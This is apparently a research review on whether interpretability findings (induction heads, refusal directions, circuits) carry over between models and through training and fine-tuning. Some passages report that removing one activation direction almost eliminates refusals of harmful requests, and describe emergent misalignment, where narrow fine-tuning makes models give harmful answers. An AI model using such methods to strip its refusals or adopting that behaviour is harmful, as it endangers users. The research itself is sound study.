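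The researchers did not expect the heads to be in the same positions. In each model, they selected every head from which they could decode the context with more than 85% accuracy, then ablated those heads and, as a control, randomly chosen ones. All four models had heads that encoded the context, and both the induction heads and the model's predictions depended on them. This is evidence that the models have similar components with similar causal effects, and they found those components with a rule that applies to any model. But the number of cases is still small. If Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as one case, there are four developers and no exceptions, so the 95% upper bound on the exception rate is 53%.

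A finding about refusal also recurred in models from different developers. *Same behavior, different mechanism* audited seven instruction-tuned models and tested refusal in the five that refused harmful requests most often. In each of the five, removing a single direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to 1.4% or less. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. But each model required a separate search for its direction. The result gives reason to expect that another model would have such a direction, but finding it would take a new search. Different models may also compute the direction from the request in different ways.

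Models differ more in how they identify indirect objects than in how they perform induction. The GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for identifying indirect objects, and the type of head whose removal does the most damage varies between models. One plausible reason is that induction helps to predict almost any text, whereas sentences with the structure used in the indirect-object task are rare, but testing this requires experiments on training.

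The same pattern can also appear in different models to different degrees. *What, Where, and How* examined how much code models share circuits between languages. It found that the ranking of cases by amount of sharing was the same across models, but the amounts differed. A researcher could therefore predict which cases would involve more sharing in a new model, but would have to measure the amount of sharing in that model.

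The most different architectures that researchers have compared are transformers and Mamba, a type of language model with no attention heads. Mamba reads text in order and keeps a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from both kinds of model, and found that most features were similar. They also found that Mamba's induction circuits had a similar structure to those in transformers, except that Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next position. They call this the off-by-one motif. In the "Marta Kowalski" example, information about "Marta" would enter the state when the model reaches "Kowalski".

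A transformer's previous-token head also records "Marta" at the position of "Kowalski", so transformers and Mamba seem to solve the same problem in much the same way. This suggests that the induction algorithm does not depend on attention heads. But ablating previous-token heads does not transfer directly to Mamba, which has no attention heads. A researcher would have to find and block the corresponding step in the state update. Similar features are weaker evidence than similar circuits, because two models may represent the same property of a text and use it for different purposes.

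### Similar representations without similar reasoning

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models trained in different ways converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether models that represent problems alike also reason about them alike. They tested 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added two with 70 and 72 billion for some checks. The 16 models came from eight families. They gave each model 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded its activations in every layer at the last token of the question.

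They compared models by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each problem and a column for each number in the activation, and let Y be the same for another model. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two models arrange the problems in the same way apart from rotation and overall scale, and it is near 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

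Usama and Chang split each model's layers at a decision point, which they defined as the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The mean similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They concluded that findings about input-processing circuits should carry over to other architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably would not.

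Usama and Chang's data do not justify such a firm rule. They took every measurement before the model had written anything, so the decision point divides layers, not stages of an answer. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Networks with random weights had a mean CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, and Usama and Chang accept that much of the similarity comes from architecture and not from learning. Since untrained networks can score about as high as 0.875, that score gives little reason to expect shared circuits in the early layers.

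Higher CKA did not correspond to more similar behaviour either. CKA between pairs of models was higher on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). A low score doesn't rule out a shared algorithm, because CKA compares everything in the activations, including information that the algorithm doesn't use.

Usama and Chang also trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answers were correct, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. As a causal test, they removed the directions that the classifier relied on, which changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a larger set of problems. They infer that the models share information about correctness but mostly do not use it. However, the classifier beat guessing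 by only about three percentage points, so it had found very little shared information, and removing it would have had a small effect even if the models did use it.

### Does the type of attention matter?

In GPT-2 and Pythia, each attention head has its own queries, keys and values. The query and the keys determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the values hold what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Venkatesh notes that most deployed frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar. If circuits form differently under it, many of the best-studied findings may not apply to the models people use.

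Venkatesh thinks they do, and attributes the concentrated circuits in Qwen2.5 to grouped-query attention, because disabling one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. But this would also make the ablation counts hard to compare between models. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values in each layer, so disabling one set affects six heads. Six such ablations on the induction task could affect 36 heads, more than the 22 that Venkatesh ablated in Pythia 1.4B. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of grouped-query attention.

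Usama and Chang report the opposite pattern. They disabled single attention heads at three depths in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Disabling the most important head changed 43% to 63% of answers in the four models they label multi-head, the type used in GPT-2, but only 20% in the two they label grouped-query. They warn that findings from multi-head models may not transfer to grouped-query ones.

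At least three of those four labels are wrong. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B use grouped-query attention. The third mislabeled model is the first-generation Gemma 2B, and *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on it, says that all eight heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values. With the labels corrected, models that share keys and values range from 20% to 63%, and the only remaining multi-head model, SmolLM2 1.7B, is at 47%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the type of attention makes a difference.

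The corrected results fit one of Venkatesh's findings, that single heads matter a great deal in Qwen2.5. But Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 also use grouped-query attention, and no head that Usama and Chang disabled in them had a comparable effect. Qwen2.5's reliance on single heads may come from something else in how Alibaba designed or trained it. As Venkatesh says, finding out would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

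## What in training causes a particular circuit to form?

To find out what makes a circuit form, researchers have to change one thing about the architecture, data or training recipe and train the model again. Trott concludes that progress on generalisation will consist of mapping these choices and the starting weights to the resulting mechanisms. Someone with that map could use what they know about a model's training to predict whether it contains a particular circuit. Researchers have come closest to this with induction heads.

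### Why repeated text rewards induction heads

Training lowers a model's loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a text contains "Marta Kowalski" and later repeats "Marta". If the model then gives "Kowalski" a probability of 1%, the loss on that token is 4.6. An induction head that raises the probability to 50% cuts the loss to 0.7, and it also lowers the loss on other repeated pairs.

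Induction heads make predictions worse when a word recurs with a different continuation. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after these heads formed. The models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

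Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. During the same window, these models became much better at in-context learning, or using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th, and this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. The researchers acknowledge that both changes could have a common cause, such as the models learning to combine layers in general.

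### What the second layer contributes

When a text contains "Marta Kowalski" and later repeats "Marta", an induction head at the second "Marta" attends to "Kowalski" only if the key at "Kowalski" matches its query for a token that follows "Marta". In the first layer, that key contains no information about the preceding token, and a previous-token head adds this information.

If this is why the circuit needs two layers, one layer should be enough when the keys get the information in some other way. Olsson and colleagues tested this with "smeared keys":

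new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. With s at 0.5, half of the key at "Kowalski" comes from "Marta". One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, as the researchers had predicted, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

The result corrects the causal argument about M. The real condition is that keys carry information about the preceding token. Models usually meet it by having two attention layers, but a one-layer model with smeared keys meets it too, so counting layers alone would give the wrong prediction for that model. Olsson and colleagues warn against inferring too much about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute to in-context learning.

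*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) provides some evidence that larger models use the same two steps. It reports how often three models correctly continued artificial repeated sequences before and after the ablation of eight or nine previous-token heads:

| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
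| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result is clearest for Pythia. OLMo hardly ever succeeded even before ablation, and in OLMoE random ablations did most of the damage that the targeted ones did. A developer who wants to stop a model like Pythia 1B from repeating private names has some reason to target its previous-token heads, although all three models did poorly on this test even when intact.

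### Holding parts of the network fixed while it trains

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened on networks during training instead of afterwards. They trained two-layer transformers with no MLPs on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each with a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give the repeated character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could not memorise them. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, while the model guessed between the two labels, and then rose abruptly to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

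To find out why the change was so sudden, Singh and colleagues fixed some activations at the values they would have in a working circuit and let the rest of the network learn. They call this clamping. They found three parts that the network has to learn:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
2. A second-layer head matches the current character to the earlier one.
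3. The second-layer head copies the label it attends to into the output.

Each part developed fairly smoothly when the other two were clamped. When only the first part was clamped, there was still a jump, but it took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

The parts slow each other's learning because the circuit's output behaves like a product of their strengths. Suppose the strengths are a, b and c, the output is abc, and the correct output is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², the push on a during training is (1 − abc) × bc. This push is about 0.01 when all three strengths are 0.1, and about 0.22 when all are 0.5. If b and c are clamped at 1 while a is still 0.1, it is 0.9. A part therefore gets almost no push until the other parts work, which is one reason training may not produce a circuit even when it would be useful.

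Adding more kinds of character to the training data made matching slower to learn without affecting copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this by training a language model.

They also trained the network with only one second-layer head active at a time, always from the same starting weights. Every head could learn the task alone. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first and strongest induction head in the full network, but the second head to emerge there was one of the slower learners alone. Even in a network this small, how each head learned alone was not enough to predict which heads would become induction heads, or in what order.

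### Changing the training data

Training data can determine whether in-context learning appears. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that in-context learning emerged when items came in clusters and when the data contained many rare classes. It was stronger when an item's meaning changed from one context to another. Natural language has all three properties. The same data did not produce in-context learning in recurrent networks, so the architecture mattered too. Newer designs may not share this limit, since Mamba also reads text through a running state and does form induction circuits.

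These experiments measured a behaviour that other circuits might also produce. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) measured the heads themselves in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Their measure was how much a head attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They varied two properties of the training text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only the repeated A and E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

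Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text, which they generated from the word-pair statistics of web pages while controlling both properties. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability 0.9. They did not form when the values were the other way round, although in both cases 9% of tokens offered a chance to copy correctly. This fits the Harry Potter example, because a head that copies unreliable pairs is usually wrong. The researchers summarised the boundary between success and failure as:

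reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The formula gives a required reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9. It is approximate, since at a frequency of 0.1 the heads already formed at a reliability of 0.3. It also summarises models the researchers had already trained, and they did not test it on new ones.

In another experiment's sequences, the current word had no influence on the next, apart from the imposed repetition. By the main measure, no induction heads formed even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, though other measures showed partial signs of them. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, near the boundary between forming and not forming, the heads formed only in text that had word categories and a few very common words among many rare ones, as natural language does. Transformers therefore need reliable repetition, not just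 long training on repetitive text, to form induction circuits, and how reliable it must be depends on the rest of the text.

A causal account also needs a test that removes the proposed cause from ordinary training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) comes close to one. It describes training on natural language while leaving out of the loss any tokens that a model could predict correctly by copying an earlier continuation, which suppressed induction throughout training. Such experiments are uncommon. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), earlier studies mostly trained on synthetic tasks, or changed the architecture or the training objective, instead of changing only the data in natural-language training.

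### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues also looked for a formula that gives the time of formation from the training settings. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text, varying the batch size B (the number of text sequences per update of the weights) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They added six Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Leaving out the models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which never formed induction heads, they had 35 models and fitted:

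number of updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The number of parameters had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed. If this holds more widely, a developer could predict when a large model will form them by training a small one with the same settings. However, Trott found that previous-token heads formed slightly earlier in larger Pythia models.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens equals updates × B × C, so B and C contribute to both sides of the comparison. In a better test, the researchers fitted the formula to 28 of the models and used it to predict the number of updates for the other seven. They repeated this with different groups of seven, and the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. That is a good result, but most of the held-out models came from the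 same set of experiments as the models used for fitting.

For Pythia, where B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Trott dated the sharp rise in Pythia's previous-token heads to around step 1,000, and induction heads should not form before the heads they depend on. The two results may be compatible, because Aoyama and colleagues date a head from when its score begins to climb, and Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. But the checkpoints are too sparse to confirm the formula's prediction precisely.

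*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, in which the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context would therefore roughly quadruple the time, whereas in the formula of Aoyama and colleagues it cuts the number of updates by about 35%. Muşat and colleagues also proved that training could change their model's weights along only 19 independent directions, three of which accounted for the induction head in their experiments.

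Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with an earlier study that used an artificial recall task. A longer context makes the right token harder to find because it contains more wrong ones. In natural text, it also provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, and these advantages seem to outweigh the difficulty. The earlier study's theory may be correct about its own task, but it would predict the wrong direction for the effect of context length in language model training.

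### The Clock and the Pizza

In the induction experiments, a change in training mostly determined whether or when one circuit formed. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied which of several algorithms a network learns when the task and data stay the same. The task was to add hours on a 59-hour clock, but a 12-hour clock is enough to illustrate the two main algorithms.

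Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, here 30° apart. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues had found this rotation method, and Chughtai and colleagues extended it to other mathematical groups. The Pizza algorithm finds the point midway between the two numbers and determines which line through the centre it lies on.

| Numbers | Answer | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
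|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 120° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 | 480°, same as 120° | 240° | 0.50 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | none | 0 |

The first two pairs both add up to 4. Their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line, and together the lines cut the disc into slices. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever the answer. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones cause errors. Networks reduce these errors by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network was 32.8% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. A Clock network with three circles was always right.

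The researchers switched between the algorithms by changing how much a network could use attention. They replaced each head's attention with a mixture:

new attention = α × (learned attention) + (1 − α) × (constant attention)

At α = 0, attention weights do not depend on the input. Low values of α produced Pizza networks and high values produced Clock networks, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher α to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues explain that the Clock adds angles, which requires multiplying the two inputs' coordinates, and attention can do this. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP computes easily.

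This rule predicts a network's algorithm from its architecture and comes with a reason why it should hold, which looks like what causal generalisation needs. But it covers only networks that arrange the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers did so, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

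Later work also disputes whether the two algorithms are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one method, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together identify a single number. Similarly, if a whole number below 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5, it must be 7.

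Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons that work on one circle. In both networks these inputs formed a flat disc, as they would if the network had added the two points. They also proved that the Clock representation cannot arise under certain symmetry conditions, and report that trained networks almost always meet these conditions. In a network that placed the two numbers' activations side by side instead of adding them, the inputs formed a doughnut-shaped surface.

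Zhong and colleagues still found that the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the Pizza network but not in the Clock network. Changing α therefore has a real effect. Whether that effect amounts to a different algorithm is disputed, and the answer depends on the level of description. Using α to predict how the outputs vary with distance would be safer than using it to predict that the network adds angles.

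### From small models to complex capabilities

No study described here predicts a complex capability of a large model, such as finding security flaws in software, from how the model was trained. Even for induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues trained models of at most 350 million parameters. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small models but did not ablate their full-scale ones.

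Induction is also an unusually easy case. A researcher can count repeated pairs in the training text and estimate how much a copying head would lower the loss. Nobody has a comparable way to count the passages where an ability to find security flaws would lower the loss. That ability probably needs many parts, and if they depend on one another as the three parts of the induction circuit do, a delay in one could delay the others. Researchers also cannot retrain the largest models dozens of times to test each proposed cause.

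*Patterning* (2026) describes a more general method for calculating which changes to the training data should produce a desired structure or behaviour. The calculation uses measurements of how the network's internal structure responds to different data. The paper reports that such changes had predictable effects on the structures that formed. If the method worked for large models, researchers could test a causal account of how a circuit forms by producing the circuit on purpose, but it is not yet known whether the method works for complex capabilities.

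A safety evaluator usually wants to know that a dangerous capability is absent. Knowing one set of conditions that produces the capability doesn't establish this, because other conditions might produce it too. Before the smeared-key experiment, for example, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that a one-layer transformer could not do what induction heads do.

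## Does a circuit survive further training?

A causal finding about a circuit is more likely to transfer to a later checkpoint of the same model than to a separately trained model. Further training starts from weights that already contain the circuit, while a separately trained model has to form its own from random weights. Each update also changes the weights only slightly, and if an update damages a circuit that still lowers the loss, later updates will tend to repair it.

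But training adjusts a network according to its outputs, and many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. Suppose two heads write the same signal with strengths a and b, and the model answers correctly when a + b = 1. The splits (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all have the same loss, so updates that improve some other skill could gradually shift the signal from one head to the other. Many training recipes also penalise large weights. If the penalty is a² + b², it is 1 when one head writes the whole signal and 0.5 when both write equal shares, so training would spread the signal over both heads without changing the model's behaviour. Further training may also stop reinforcing the circuit, or favour a competing one.

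### Circuits across 300 billion tokens

The fullest study of circuits during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, is on older and fairly small models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used the 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, which span 300 billion tokens. They tested behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but searched for circuits only up to 2.8 billion because of the computing cost. There were four tasks:

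- identifying indirect objects
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- choosing "are" instead of "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

This meant finding 616 circuits per model, too many to patch each connection separately. Tigges and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a connection's activation were replaced with the one from a corrupted prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

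Once a model had learned a task, it rarely got worse at it, but the attention heads that performed the task changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main one, head 5.9, lost this behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 began to show it.

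To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model identifies indirect objects. The main steps match those in GPT-2 small, except that some heads in the last step lower the score of the wrong name. For each step, the researchers calculated:

share = (effect of ablating the heads in that step) / (effect of ablating every component that could influence the same target)

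They calculated the shares at every checkpoint of this model after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and did not shift sharply when individual heads changed function.

If a developer found at 20 billion training tokens that head 4.6 moves names, then ablated it at 40 billion, the head would no longer be doing that job, though the description of the algorithm would still be correct. These findings are good evidence that the algorithm persists when different heads carry it out, but they cover one task in one family of models. A share of 50% also means that other components could account for the other half. The researchers identified the heads by their function anew at each checkpoint, so anyone who wants to intervene on the circuit has to repeat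 that search.

Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the circuits' membership changed. They divided the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 would score 15 / 25 = 0.6. Larger models had more stable circuits, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training.

Later work makes such overlap scores harder to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied two circuit-finding methods to the same models and tasks, and the circuits from the two methods overlapped by 0.23 on average. Circuits that one method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Moderate overlap between circuits from two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that a task-specific circuit persisted, and low overlap may reflect the use of a different method for each checkpoint.

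The same paper followed OLMo-2-1B, a newer model than Pythia, through its whole pretraining. Circuits for individual prompts shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens and fewer afterwards, so a circuit averaged over many prompts may describe each prompt less well as training continues. The model's accuracy was near chance for most of training, so the experiment could not establish how much the shared components mattered.

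### When training removes an ability

Training can also remove an ability while the loss continues to fall. Several of the researchers who later clamped parts of an induction circuit showed this in small transformers in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by another character to label. Unlike in the clamping study, each character always had the same label, and the context always included examples of the character to be labelled. The network could therefore copy the label from the context or memorise it in its weights.

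Singh and colleagues tested the two strategies separately. To test copying, they gave characters the labels 0 and 1 at random, so memorised labels were no help and guessing would score 50%. To test memory, they left the character in question out of the context. Copying emerged first and later disappeared, while memory slowly improved. Most of their experiments ran for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with this set-up had stopped after 500,000, before copying reached its peak.

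Deeper networks also lost the ability to learn in context. The decline was more gradual with more kinds of character, and with a moderate imbalance in which a few characters were common and many were rare. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the loss. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) tests the cause more directly. Training normally ends up favouring a strategy that relies more on the weights. When the example in the context matched the one to be labelled, training no longer favoured that strategy, and in-context learning persisted.

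Language models are probably less likely to lose induction altogether, because they cannot have memorised a name that appears only in a new document. Copying therefore remains useful however long training lasts, which was not true in the experiment. The risk is greater for text that a model sees often enough to memorise. The training loss does not reveal such a change, which is one reason to repeat capability tests on successive checkpoints.

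### Fine-tuning for a new purpose

Fine-tuning usually changes the training data more abruptly than continued pretraining does. The best-known evidence that a circuit can survive fine-tuning comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They told models what was in seven boxes, in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", then asked what one box contained. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that does this task. Some of these heads find the position of the right object in the list and pass it to others, which retrieve the object.

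They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, without searching for a new circuit. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | users' conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
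| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, with all weights adjusted | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%, so the original circuit clearly survived. The circuit explains much less of the improvement from fine-tuning. Arithmetic training raised Goat's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of the original 72-head circuit by only 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original heads, and the added heads had the same kinds of functions.

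Next, Prakash and colleagues ran one prompt through both models and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. The two models must therefore represent the object in compatible ways, which is expected because the fine-tuned model started from Llama-7B's weights. The result is weaker evidence about where the improvement arose, because those heads' outputs also reflect any better processing earlier in the fine-tuned model. They caution that they studied one task and three fine-tunes.

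Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, reached a less reassuring conclusion with two later models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned each model on the task they were studying for ten passes through the data and searched for the circuit repeatedly along the way. Their measure of change adds up, over all connections, how far each one's causal effect has moved:

distance = Σ |effect before − effect after|

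Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLPs. The model was already over 85% accurate on a task about gender, but further training still made large changes to the circuit for that task and replaced many of its important components.

The distance alone does not distinguish a circuit that moves from one that grows stronger. If three connections have effects of 4, 2 and 0, doubling them all gives a distance of 6, though their relative effects are unchanged. Changing the effects to 0, 2 and 4, so that the largest is now at the third connection, gives a distance of 8. The replacement of components is better evidence that a circuit has moved.

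The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Prakash and colleagues asked whether the original heads could still perform most of the task after training on other data, while Chen and colleagues asked whether the most important components stayed the same after training on the task itself. The second question matters for a common procedure in which developers locate a circuit, freeze everything else and train only the circuit. If unrestricted training would have shifted the computation to other components, freezing them prevents that shift. Chen and colleagues think this procedure has seemed successful mainly because people apply it to stored facts, which depend more on MLPs.

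Further training can rewire a circuit without replacing its components. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared successive checkpoints during fine-tuning on mathematical tasks and found that connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. The changes became smaller as accuracy improved. These results suggest that a list of the heads in a circuit will transfer to a fine-tuned model more reliably than a diagram of their connections.

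Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. It adjusts the weights according to how well the model's own answers score. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared circuits before and after supervised fine-tuning and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The researchers disabled heads that were in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's to see whether reasoning suffered. They interpret these heads as part of newly acquired reasoning circuits. But a head that was slightly too weak to count before training would also appear new after a small increase, so its absence from the earlier circuit doesn't show that it had no such function before.

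### Do fine-tunes of one model share a direction?

When two models are fine-tuned separately from the same base model, neither builds on what the other learned. But both start with the base model's internal representations, so a direction in the activations that affects behaviour in one might also affect it in the other.

Researchers have tested this on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction linked to this behaviour from one fine-tuned model's activations and asked whether it also affected other models fine-tuned from the same base model. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), they found that models fine-tuned on different data had very similar directions,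 with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Soligo and colleagues concluded that the models converge on a shared representation of misalignment.

Li and colleagues suspected that the datasets were too alike, because all contained bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. They repeated the comparison in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and added insecure code. The medical and financial directions had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated, at −0.04. Format accounted for part of the gap. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the direction from the same medical advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original medical direction.

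They also tested the directions causally. The Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Removing a direction that reduces misalignment in one fine-tuned model can therefore increase it in another, even when both started from identical weights.

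Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in activations to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions Nadaf found to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

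This experiment goes further than finding similar directions in finished models, because it connects what fine-tuning produces to something present beforehand. But it used only one model, and the intervention that prevented misalignment also stopped the model from learning the behaviour in the fine-tuning data. Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 between separately trained fine-tunes, but the published fine-tunes in the study were all trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found agreement for that kind of data.

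The base model can also help predict which prompts a harmful fine-tune will affect. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the base model's activations on each of 822 prompts and its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. A causal account should make predictions like this, using facts available before the fine-tuned model exists. But distance hardly predicted which paraphrases of the same question would draw worse answers.

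### Model diffing with crosscoders

Repeating every analysis after each round of training would take a lot of work, so it would help to know what the training changed. Model diffing is the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and algorithms. A researcher could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and compare the features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that matching these features is prone to error because separately trained autoencoders learn partly different ones.

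A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both models. It receives the two models' activations on the same text and reconstructs each as a weighted sum, plus a constant:

base activation ≈ Σ_j f_j × d_j(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ_j f_j × d_j(chat)

The strength f_j of feature j is the same in both sums, but each model has its own direction d_j for the feature. A direction of length near zero suggests that the model does not use the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths with a score:

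score = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / (larger of the two)]

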